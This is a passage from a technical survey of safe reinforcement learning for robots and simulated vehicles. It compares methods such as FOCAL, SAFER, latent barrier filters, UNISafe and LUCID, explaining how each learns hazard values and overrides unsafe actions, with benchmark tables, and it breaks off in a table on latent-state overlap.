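*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a conditional VAE, but to generate examples of what to avoid, while a separate network chooses the actions. The encoder and decoder also receive the total cost still to come in the recorded trajectory and a feasibility score F. F is the expected maximum of the discounted future costs, cut off after H steps. Cen and colleagues trained their latent state to predict the same score without the cutoff. Here, F is calculated for the recorded behaviour rather than the best policy. With γ = 0.95, the braking car that will crash in 12 steps has a score of 0.54.

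The decoder outputs a state as well as an action. The program uses it to build two sets of artificial examples:

- **Unsafe examples.** The program decodes random values of z, and a classifier keeps the pairs that it judges unsafe. The classifier learns from recorded pairs, with F above 0.5 as the unsafe label.
- **Unfamiliar examples.** The program asks the decoder for a score and a remaining cost slightly outside the range in the data. It then encodes and decodes the result again and keeps it if the reconstruction error is unusually high.

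During policy training, Tao and colleagues raise the estimated cost of both kinds of example above one threshold and lower their estimated reward below another, so the policy has no reason to choose them. The designer can use the feasibility score to request examples by how soon a violation follows, which lets the critics learn to avoid a state before any cost appears.

On nine DSRL tasks, the method had an average reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08, and it met the cost limit on all nine. CDT had a slightly higher average reward, 0.74, but its average cost was 1.11. Another experiment varied the threshold on F, which sets how early the classifier labels a pair unsafe. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

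| Steps of warning (threshold on F) | 1 (0.95) | 6 (0.75) | 14 (0.50) | 24 (0.30) | 45 (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circle | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.00 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.97 / 4.50 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.03 |
| Four-legged robot with speed limit | 1.21 / 2.66 | 0.89 / 1.22 | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

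(The paper gives 32 steps for the lowest threshold, but 0.95 raised to the power of 45 is about 0.10.)

One step of warning was too late on every task, just as labeling only collisions is too late for the braking car. With 45 steps, the robot on the last task earned no reward. These results are good evidence that the timing of the labels matters, but not that the conditional VAE needs the feasibility score as an input. The threshold changes only the classifier's labels, and Tao and colleagues report no test without the score.

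### Different goals for feasible and infeasible states

LSPC minimises expected cost, so it can allow a violation in one place if that means fewer elsewhere. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCAL, which instead trains the decoder differently depending on whether a violation is still avoidable. FOCAL first learns the hazard values V(s) and Q(s, a), which are positive when a violation is unavoidable. These values are based on a signal h, which is −1 for a step without cost and 25 for a step with cost.

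Using 25 reduces the sign errors that discounting can cause. If h is −1 or 1 and γ = 0.99, a state has a negative value when an unavoidable violation is more than 68 steps away. Replacing 1 with 25 keeps the value positive for up to 324 steps.

The loss for a recorded pair (s, a), with reconstruction â, has two branches:

- **Feasible**, if V(s) ≤ 0 and Q(s, a) ≤ 0:  ‖a − â‖² − λᵣ Qʳ(s, â)
- **Infeasible**, if V(s) > 0 and Q(s, a) > 0:  ‖a − â‖² + λₕ Q(s, â)

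Both branches include the usual KL term. Training moves the decoded action from the recorded one towards higher reward in the feasible branch and towards a lower hazard value in the infeasible branch. Each example uses either reward or hazard, so training needs no weight to balance the two.

When the car is 10.5 m from the obstacle, a recorded example in which the driver brakes belongs to the feasible branch. If the driver coasts instead, V ≤ 0 but Q > 0, so the action is unsafe even though the state is feasible, and the program leaves the example out. At 8 m, every action belongs to the infeasible branch. Since h is 25 for any collision, the hazard value doesn't depend on how severe the impact is, but discounting makes a later collision slightly better than an earlier one.

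The program also leaves out examples with V > 0 and Q ≤ 0, where the action is rated safe but the state is rated as having no safe actions. Keswani and colleagues attribute these contradictions to errors in the networks, but the loss for V can produce them too. To avoid judging actions that are missing from the data, they compute V as an uneven average of Q over the recorded actions instead of the lowest Q over all possible actions. In this average, overestimating a recorded Q counts nine times as much as underestimating it. If half the recorded actions in a state have Q = −1 and half have Q = 25, the average is 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible and the safe half of its examples drops out of training.

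By the same arithmetic, this happens whenever more than about 26 per cent of the recorded actions in a state lead to a violation. Keswani and colleagues counted contradictions on only one task, where these made up less than 5 per cent of examples and including them made little difference. Contradictions could be more common in datasets with more unsafe behaviour.

### How exponential weights magnify errors

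FOCAL's loss uses the critic's estimate directly, while LSPC puts it in an exponent. With an inverse temperature of 2, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by e², or 7.4, and overestimating it by 2 multiplies the weight by 55. Overestimates add more to the average weight than underestimates take away, so even errors that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 make it 7.4 times what it should be.

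Keswani and colleagues express this through the variance of the training update when the critic's error has standard deviation σ:

- exponential weights: proportional to exp(σ²/τ²) · [ exp(σ²/τ²) − 1 ], where τ is the temperature, here 0.5
- FOCAL: at most a constant times σ²

Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the first expression by about 630 and the second by 4.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the exponential method. Practical versions cap the weight, at 200 in LSPC, which bounds the variance but gives the same weight to every action that would exceed the cap. FOCAL's constant can also be large, for example if a small change in the decoder's parameters changes its actions a lot. Weighted imitation can only make recorded actions more or less likely, whereas following the slope of a critic can lead to an action that isn't in the dataset. The squared error in FOCAL's loss limits how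 far the action moves but doesn't rule out such actions.

The experimental result is consistent with the theory. Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's reward and hazard terms with capped exponential weights and changed nothing else. On both tasks they tried, the cost then varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points, while the original method's cost stayed below it.

### A prior that narrows near danger

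When FOCAL's policy acts, it samples z from a normal distribution whose standard deviation depends on the state:

scale = −V(s), but never below 0.1 or above 1

A hazard value of −1 gives the full scale of 1, −0.6 gives 0.6, and any value above −0.1 gives 0.1. The decoded actions therefore stay closer to the one at the centre of the prior in more dangerous states.

Since h is either −1 or 25, an exact, undiscounted hazard value would be −1 if the agent could still avoid every violation and 25 if it couldn't. Values in between come mainly from discounting, chance and the uneven average over recorded actions. For example, V is −0.6 if about 12 per cent of the recorded actions in a state have Q = 25 and the rest have Q = −1. The scale thus measures how often the recorded behaviour led to a violation from that state, which may be a useful warning even when a better policy would be safe. The scale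 was between the two limits in 50 per cent of the states visited on a hopping task and 39 per cent on a drone task.

The program then clips every number in z to between −0.5 and 0.5. This changes 62 per cent of the numbers at a scale of 1 and 40 per cent at a scale of 0.6, so the two scales differ less than their values suggest. The policy decodes 16 candidates, discards those with Q > 0, and picks the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none is left, it picks the candidate with the lowest hazard.

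### Benchmark results under a stricter limit

Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 DSRL tasks and retrained the earlier methods for comparison. The table again gives average reward, then cost.

| Method | MetaDrive | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.25 / 1.45 | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 |
| LSPC, reward-seeking | 0.59 / 1.22 | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 |
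| FOCAL | 0.35 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 |

Only FOCAL and FISOR had an average cost within the limit on every task. LSPC exceeded it on 11 of the 26, mainly because the limits were stricter than in the original test, which all of its new results would have passed. In that test, Koirala and colleagues averaged the results over three limits, so a driving policy could pass with a cost of up to about 17 per episode, compared with 5 here. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, the maximum was 34 in the original test and 10 here.

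FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR on the robot tasks, but FISOR earned more on six of the nine driving tasks, with about a third of FOCAL's safety cost. FOCAL is faster, taking 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR's diffusion model.

FOCAL only narrowly meets the cost limit on some tasks. On one goal task, its average cost over three training runs was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

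The hazard estimates are also far from perfect. On the three tasks where Keswani and colleagues could measure it, the critic had approved 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the actions that were followed by a violation. Some of this error may come from later mistakes by the policy. The low average cost on the benchmark doesn't show that the policy is safe in every state.

Unsafe trajectories were useful for training. When Keswani and colleagues trained only on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest safety cost, the policy stayed safe, but reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on the hopping task and from 0.81 to 0.46 on the four-legged robot task. Reward hardly changed on a third task. Having less data may explain part of the drop.

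### Likely actions that are unsafe

LSPC and FOCAL both treat the centre of the prior as the safest place to choose latent values from. This can fail even if every recorded action is safe. Suppose half the recorded drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, and the encoder places the two groups at z = −1 and z = 1. The decoder may map z = 0, the centre of the prior, to the average of the two actions, which is driving straight into the obstacle.

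In FOCAL's tests on a drone task, using a smaller fixed scale to keep the 16 candidates closer to the centre made the policy less safe. The cost rose from 0.80 at a scale of 1 to 1.26 at 0.5 and 1.33 at 0.1, compared with 0.58 for the adaptive scale. The candidates may have become so similar that discarding the dangerous ones no longer helped.

*SAFER* tested the assumption on a robot arm that has to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. It trained PARROT, an earlier method that learns a mapping from z and the state to useful actions, only on safe and successful trajectories. On held-out data, PARROT assigned high likelihood to unsafe actions. Training only on safe actions gives a model no signal to make unsafe ones unlikely, and generative models are known to assign high likelihood to some inputs unlike their training data.

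This had consequences when new agents used the mapping to learn six grasping tasks by trial and error, for 50,000 steps each. The table gives totals and averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Violations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 9,656 | 0.4% |
| PARROT | 10,539 | 15.8% |
| *SAFER* without the contrastive loss | 18,481 | 12.7% |
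| *SAFER* | 2,840 | 60.6% |

Training only on safe examples led to about as many violations as no prior training, although the agent that learned from scratch rarely completed a task. More than half of PARROT's violations came from one task, where the results varied widely between runs. On two of the other tasks, *SAFER*'s advantage over PARROT was no larger than the variation between runs.

The remedy in *SAFER* has three parts. The first is a loss that uses unsafe examples as well as safe ones. Training maximises

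log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c) − KL( q(c) ‖ p(c) )

so safe actions become more likely and unsafe ones less so. The second part is the safety variable c, which the encoder computes from the last 16 camera images, since an earlier image may show an obstacle that the current one doesn't. Without c, the success rate never exceeded 10 per cent on two of the tasks, compared with 87 and 54 per cent for the full method.

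The third part sets the limit on z from data instead of by hand. The mapping is invertible, so the program can compute the exact z of every recorded action. It then shrinks the allowed range until at most 15 per cent of the recorded actions inside it are unsafe. In a sweep on one task, a much tighter range reduced violations further, but the agent rarely succeeded.

*SAFER* includes a proof that some range of z contains only safe actions, assuming that safe actions are always far more likely than unsafe ones. The proof treats more likely actions as having a z closer to zero. That doesn't follow, because an action's likelihood also depends on how much the mapping stretches or compresses the space around it. If the mapping squeezes the values of z between 2 and 3 into a narrow band of actions, those actions can be very likely even though their z is far from zero.

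The limit of 15 per cent is also an average over the whole dataset. A range could meet this limit even if every action is safe when the arm is in open space and most are unsafe when the gripper is inside the container. A designer who uses such a range in *SAFER* or in a conditional VAE should therefore measure the share of unsafe actions separately for states close to a violation.

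## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

A policy can meet its cost limit on average and still propose a dangerous action at a particular moment. A safety filter can override that action regardless of how the policy was trained, and the same filter can also guard a person using a joystick. Latent shielding could not detect dangers that arose after its simulations ended. Nakamura and colleagues learn a hazard value in advance that accounts for later danger, so their filter has to predict only one step at run time.

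### Building a latent safety filter

The procedure has four stages:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. For a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues used DINO-WM, which takes features of each image from a frozen, pretrained encoder and learns to predict the next features.
2. Train a failure classifier h(z) on the latent states of labelled images. Its output should be positive in a failure and negative otherwise, and the loss penalises outputs that are on the wrong side of zero or too close to it.
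3. Learn the hazard value V and a backup policy inside the world model. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded image, and the discounted hazard recursion uses h and the predicted next latent state. The backup policy learns to pick the action with the lowest hazard value.
4. At run time, predict the latent state z′ that the proposed action would lead to. If V(z′) < −ε, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

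The margin ε allows for errors and delays. On the robot arm it was 0.3, and the filter ran 15 times a second. The filter can only avoid outcomes that the world model can predict, so the recordings in stage 1 must include some failures.

### Tests on a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

In the navigation test, a simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 m. A car heading for the obstacle's centre must start turning at least 0.52 m before the edge, so the infeasible region extends well beyond the obstacle.

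The latent filter received camera images and the car's heading. A second filter learned its hazard value from the true position and dynamics. An exact numerical solution provided the ground truth for both. The error rates below are calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect classifications.

| Measure | True-state filter | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
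| Unsafe states classified as safe | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Starting states the backup policy kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

Working from images therefore reduced the latent filter's performance only slightly here, and most of its classification errors labeled safe states as unsafe. The filter also had good data, because the recorded drives covered every action. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision.

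In the next test, there was no simple distance to learn from. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier raised the alarm at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, while the hazard value did so at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36 per cent and the filtered policy in 20 per cent. Both policies completed the task in all their other runs.

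A competing filter, which estimated the discounted probability of a violation, was much harder to tune. With a risk limit of 0.1, it failed in 28 per cent of runs and left 4 per cent unfinished. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced failures only to 22 per cent and left 70 per cent of runs unfinished.

The real arm's task was to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers deliberately trained one policy on bad demonstrations, which lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, it spilled only one sweet. A policy trained on good demonstrations spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

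The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. In one case it began to override the arm before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original, while the transition model had learned only how the original bag moves.

### Constant switching, stalling and smoother corrections

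A switching filter leaves the task policy in control until the hazard value reaches a threshold, then gives the backup policy full control. Suppose a car's goal lies directly behind an obstacle. At the threshold, the backup policy steers away. A step later the hazard value is acceptable again, so the task policy steers back towards the obstacle. At 20 steps a second, control can change hands many times before the car gets past, with the hazard value hovering around the threshold.

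The agent stalls when the hazard value never recovers enough for the filter to return control to the task policy, or when the task policy keeps proposing the same forbidden action. In both cases the agent makes no progress on the task, even though it doesn't violate the safety constraint.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace the switch with a barrier condition like that of Zhan and colleagues, which limits how quickly the agent may approach danger. Let B = −V, so that B is positive in feasible states, and let B(z, a) be the value after action a. Apart from a small allowance for error, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

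B(z, a) ≥ α B(z),  with α between 0 and 1

For the braking car, B is the distance to spare. At 10 m/s with the obstacle 12 m ahead, B is 2 m. If the policy outputs coasting, a switching filter with no margin allows it for one step of 0.1 seconds, which leaves 1 m to spare, and then brakes at the full 5 m/s². With α = 0.9, the barrier filter requires at least 1.8 m to spare after the first step. Braking at about 4 m/s² achieves this, so the barrier filter intervenes earlier and brakes less hard.

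The calculation works because B falls steadily as the car gets closer. A hazard value learned from a yes-or-no classifier may instead stay near −1 in almost all feasible states and jump to 1 at the boundary. Two metres from the boundary, coasting and braking then get nearly the same value, so the filter accepts both. Their values differ only once full braking is the only option left, so the filter goes straight from not intervening to braking fully.

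Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues shape the classifier's output with a gradient penalty borrowed from generative adversarial networks. They pick random points on straight lines between safe and unsafe latent states and penalise the classifier if its slope at those points differs from a chosen value. Other terms push the outputs for the two classes apart and keep their signs correct. The largest change in the output during a single step fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the F1 score rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.991.

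This needs only safe and unsafe labels. However, the loss does not tie the slope to physical distance, so a latent space that places dissimilar situations close together could still give a smooth but misleading margin. The supporting theorem bounds the steepness of the hazard value by that of the classifier, but only if γ times the factor by which nearby states can separate in one step is below 1. The separation factor is about 1.05 for the simulated car, so γ would have to be below about 0.95.

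A barrier filter also depends more on the critic than a switching filter, which uses it mainly near the boundary. A barrier filter has to compare many actions that the task policy might take but the backup policy never would, so the critic trains on equal shares of imagined rollouts from both policies. In a robot test without this mixture, the filter let the robot move erratically and spill sweets in 20 per cent of trials.

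In simulation, the average correction to the car's turn rate was 1.1, compared with 2.0 for a switching filter with the same hazard value, and neither had a collision. The 45 per cent reduction is partly due to the choice of comparison, because a switching filter with the ordinary classifier averaged 1.5, though it kept only 97 per cent of runs safe.

The robot results show the practical benefit more clearly. They cover 60 trials per filter, 20 from each of three starting positions.

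| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but did not increase the overall number of completed lifts. Most of the barrier filter's gain came from one starting position, where success rose from 10 to 100 per cent. From another position, it still stalled in 60 per cent of trials, sometimes because its corrections took the policy into situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

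### Showing the filter what to avoid

These filters have a single definition of failure built in, and changing it means learning a new hazard value. AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, avoids this retraining by taking its definition from the user's picture. The similarity measure described earlier replaces the failure classifier, and the picture's latent state becomes an extra input to the hazard value and the backup policy. Training uses random images from the recorded data as the forbidden situation, so both networks are trained on many definitions of failure.

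In a simulated car task with 50 different forbidden positions, AnySafe's backup policy kept the car safe from 92.4 per cent of the starting states where this was feasible. The figure was 90.8 per cent for a latent filter built for one fixed position and 98.8 per cent for an adaptable filter with access to the true state. The fixed filter's hazard value was more accurate than AnySafe's, accepting 4.1 per cent of unsafe states as safe, half AnySafe's share.

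In an ablation, Agrawal and colleagues gave the hazard value and backup policy only the similarity network's output for both the current state and the forbidden one, and the share of starting states kept safe fell to 50.4 per cent. The output retained the car's position but not its heading. A representation that is good for recognising a forbidden situation can therefore lack information the agent needs to avoid it.

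The user can also choose how much distance to keep. With thresholds calibrated for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, including a small extra margin. On a real robot arm sweeping chocolates across a table, AnySafe responded to a forbidden area that lay between two others, while three fixed filters trained for separate areas missed it.

The picture has to resemble the world model's training data. For the sweeping task, the researchers trained the similarity measure on object positions from 300 trajectories.

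### Checking a remaining budget

Some tasks allow a limited amount of cost, so an action that is acceptable early in an episode may exceed the limit later. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that adapt in context. Such an agent adjusts to a new task by using the history of its earlier episodes as input, while its network weights stay fixed.

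The encoder turns this history and the current state into a latent state z. Several critics estimate the future cost of each action, and the shield uses the highest estimate, Q⁺. The margin for action a is

b(a) = remaining budget − Q⁺(z, a)

When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by exp(b) if the margin b is negative, leaves it unchanged otherwise, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the remaining budget is 3, and the policy gives a probability of 80 per cent to an action with a predicted cost of 5 and 20 per cent to one with a predicted cost of 2. The first action has a margin of 3 − 5 = −2, so the shield multiplies its probability by exp(−2), or about 0.14. After rescaling, the agent still chooses that action about 35 per cent of the time.

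The soft shield is much weaker than an override. Kwon and colleagues also tried a hard version that excludes actions with negative margins, and found similar results in most environments. They prefer the soft version because it doesn't let an error in the critics rule out an action completely. They also prove that one step reduces the margin by no more than the sum of two error terms, one for the critics and one for the latent predictions. Small losses can add up, so an agent that loses 0.05 per step could be 10 over budget after 200 steps. The proof does not guarantee that the soft shield, which can pick actions with negative margins, will stay within budget.

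The table compares the shield with SCARED, the policy it modifies, averaged over the adaptation episodes.

| Environment | SCARED: return | With shield: return | SCARED: cost | With shield: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On two navigation tasks, cost started higher than SCARED's but fell below it by the second or third episode. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cost fell by 81 per cent, but return also fell by 39 per cent. The shield may have been too cautious there because HalfCheetah had the largest latent prediction error of the five environments. Budgets near zero were also a problem, since even a small error then leads to a violation.

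### When the model predicts an escape that does not exist

A filter can also underestimate danger. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the world model's training data never show it entering the rectangle. When the researchers used the model to predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A hazard value learned from such predictions therefore rates driving into the rectangle as a way to reach safety. The backup policy may even steer towards it, because it searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome.

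The jump is an unfamiliar transition to a familiar position, so checking whether the predicted latent state looks familiar is not enough. UNISafe, the filter in this work, therefore trains several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and measures their disagreement u. Each network outputs a normal distribution, and u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero and the spread is attributed to chance alone. If their predictions are narrow but different, u is high, which suggests that the data were not enough to determine the outcome.

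UNISafe then changes the definition of failure:

h′(z, u) = max{ h(z), κ(u − θ) }

where θ is the uncertainty threshold and κ sets the scale. A transition counts as a failure if it leads to a known failure or if u exceeds θ. The usual recursion spreads this backwards, so the filter also avoids states from which every route leads to failure or unfamiliar territory.

Conformal calibration sets θ from held-out trajectories of the same kind as the training data. For each trajectory, it finds a level that most transitions stay below, then sets θ above most of these levels. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but it can't guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will detect, because there are no examples of them to calibrate on.

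The proportion of unsafe states a filter detects depends heavily on its threshold, θ. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states, but raising θ by 0.3 reduced this to 43 per cent. A filter that measured familiarity from the latent state alone detected 56 per cent, while one that applied the same type of density estimate to the state and action together detected 87 per cent.

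The table summarizes 1,000 simulated runs per filter in which a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack. The variance version uses a simpler measure of disagreement that doesn't separate missing knowledge from chance.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
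| UNISafe, variance version | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Compared with the ordinary latent filter, UNISafe cut failures by a third and overrode about five times as many steps. Success rose by only four points, so most of the failures it prevented became unfinished runs. The variance version failed slightly less often than UNISafe but was so cautious that it was less useful than no filter. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower.

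### Confidently wrong predictions

Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery region as it had in the training data. UNISafe's networks had all learned the old speed, so their disagreement score stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

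Another filter, ACoFi, tightens its threshold when a hazard estimate disagrees with the value the recursion gives one step later. It crashed too, because a critic trained inside a wrong model can be consistent with that model. This kind of failure is hard to see in a log because the hazard value looks acceptable and the uncertainty score is low, so the filter keeps accepting actions until it is too late. The warning sign is a gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computed from the next image.

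Cao and Bansal use this gap directly. Their filter draws a ball around each predicted latent state and judges the action by the highest hazard value it can find inside:

V̄(z′) = max V(z) over all z with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ r

The filter sets the radius r to a quantile of the errors observed so far, up to a calibrated maximum. It starts at the maximum, when there are few errors to base the quantile on. In the experiments, the target was for one error in five to exceed the radius. Each error outside the ball raised the quantile level by four percentage points, and each error inside lowered it by one. In the slippery region, the error rose at once, the ball grew, and the backup policy turned the car away in time.

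UNISafe, by contrast, intervened too often in a simulated task where an arm carries a globe past a vase. Its uncertainty score repeatedly crossed the threshold, the backup policy took over each time, and the arm stalled. When Cao and Bansal also changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. Their own filter completed the most runs under these changes and failed much less often than ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter.

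They then made 480 runs with a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed. With images delayed by ten frames, about two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued about twice as many failed throws as the best competitor. When the movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also rescued many throws, because it flagged the action as unfamiliar. Their filter took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, which is still fast enough for a robot running at 15 steps a second.

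The coverage theorem offers much less assurance than these results. With the settings used on the robot and a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with at least 75 per cent probability that errors exceed the radius in at most 62 per cent of steps. It does not directly cover safety violations. The filter is reactive, so it works best when the model makes noticeable mistakes before the dangerous moment. If the first large error is about the dangerous action itself, the filter may not have time to adapt.

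### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

Even when a world model predicts several possible outcomes for an action, the hazard value may be misleading because the ordinary filter averages over them. If an action leads to a state with V = −1 nine times out of ten and to one with V = 1 otherwise, the average is −0.8. The filter therefore accepts the action, even though one time in ten it leads to a state from which no policy can avoid a violation.

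Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, add an opponent to the training. After the filter's policy picks an action, the opponent shifts the predicted distribution of next latent states towards the most dangerous outcome:

V(z) = max{ h(z), minₐ max over p of E[ V(z′) ] },  with z′ drawn from p

The distribution p must meet two conditions, both calibrated on held-out trajectories. Its KL divergence from the model's prediction must stay below a limit, and the latent states it produces must resemble those the model was trained on. Without the second condition, the opponent can choose a p that predicts impossible failures, much as an ordinary backup policy can rely on a predicted escape that doesn't exist.

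One test used a car whose steering reversed at random, and another used a car that random disturbances pushed off course. The table compares the method, LUCID, with a filter that averages over outcomes.

| Measure | Reversed steering: average | LUCID | Random pushes: average | LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe | 13.0% | 4.6% | 33.7% | 6.6% |
| Runs that failed | 11.4% | 3.8% | 21.8% | 2.1% |

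When Seo and Bajcsy removed the familiarity condition, the filter classified 38 per cent of safe states as unsafe in the steering test and 76 per cent in the other. Doubling the KL limit was nearly as bad in the second test, and halving it made the filter miss 27 per cent of unsafe states.

In the next experiment, a simulated arm slid one block onto another, with friction, mass and bounciness varying between runs. One task policy failed in 54 per cent of runs, both without a filter and with the averaging filter. LUCID reduced the failure rate to 19 per cent and raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. Without the familiarity condition, the robot never completed the task.

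Fewer failures did not always mean more completed tasks. In another test, the arm replayed each of 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings. LUCID cut failures from 47 to 11 per cent, but success stayed almost the same, at 34 per cent compared with 33. More than half of the runs with LUCID ended with neither a failure nor a completed task. That trade-off is worthwhile if a failure breaks something, but not if the robot can simply try again.

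In tests with a real robot arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction, which the world model could not observe directly, by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. The method depends on the real outcome being among those the model predicts as plausible. On a surface far more slippery than any in the training data, the outcome could fall outside that set, and the filter would then guard against the wrong worst case.

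## Testing whether the representation keeps safe and unsafe states apart

If a safe state and an unsafe state share a latent state, a simple classifier can't tell them apart. Mootz and colleagues note that a hazard value, a barrier function or a monitor of the world model's errors can't either. Training the decision rule for longer can't fix this, and a rule that decides at random can only give both states the same probability of being classed as unsafe.

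The representation needs its own tests because good predictions and high reward don't show that it keeps safe and unsafe states apart. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action.

### What the sensor missed and what the encoder dropped

A second encoder that reads the same observations can recover information the first one dropped, but information missing from those observations has to come from another sensor or a longer observation history.

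Kim and colleagues studied how the choice of sensor affects a latent safety filter, using a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must stay below 72°C. An infrared camera shows the temperature, while an ordinary camera shows only whether some of the wax has melted. They trained one filter with both cameras and another with the ordinary camera alone. In 20 trials each, the filter trained with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the filter trained without it left the pan on the hotplate in 85 per cent of trials.

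In one simulation, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but the ordinary camera shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves. The safety classifier could detect overheating only by the visible burn, so it classified staying in the heat as safe and driving out as a failure. As a result, the backup policy trained on those images learned to stop inside the region.

To measure how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y, Kim and colleagues estimate the share of the uncertainty that X removes:

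[ H(Y) − H(Y | X) ] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. For the wax, the estimate was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with infrared. The ordinary camera looked much closer to infrared on plain accuracy, with 87 per cent against 97 per cent. When safe and unsafe examples counted equally, the ordinary camera's accuracy was only 63 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

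The estimate comes from a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output, so a low value may mean that the sensor lacks the information, the encoder dropped it, or a linear classifier can't extract it. Training a larger network on the raw observations would help distinguish these causes.

Kim and colleagues also trained a world model that receives only ordinary images but has to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The estimate stayed low, at 0.15, because the input was no richer. The resulting filter nevertheless lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't detect when to act, and it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared. It seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger.

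A representation can also identify violations but fail to predict them. In another task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. From camera images, a classifier recognised spills with 99 per cent accuracy. But in more than half of 50 pours that ended in a spill, the camera-only world model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent. With a touch sensor on the arm's finger, this happened once.

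### Overlap and the safe actions it costs

Two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent state, because latent states are continuous. Mootz and colleagues therefore divide the latent states and actions into small cells and treat everything in a cell as alike. They call a transition a hazard if it leads to a violation even when the backup policy takes over after the action. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

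For example, take 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
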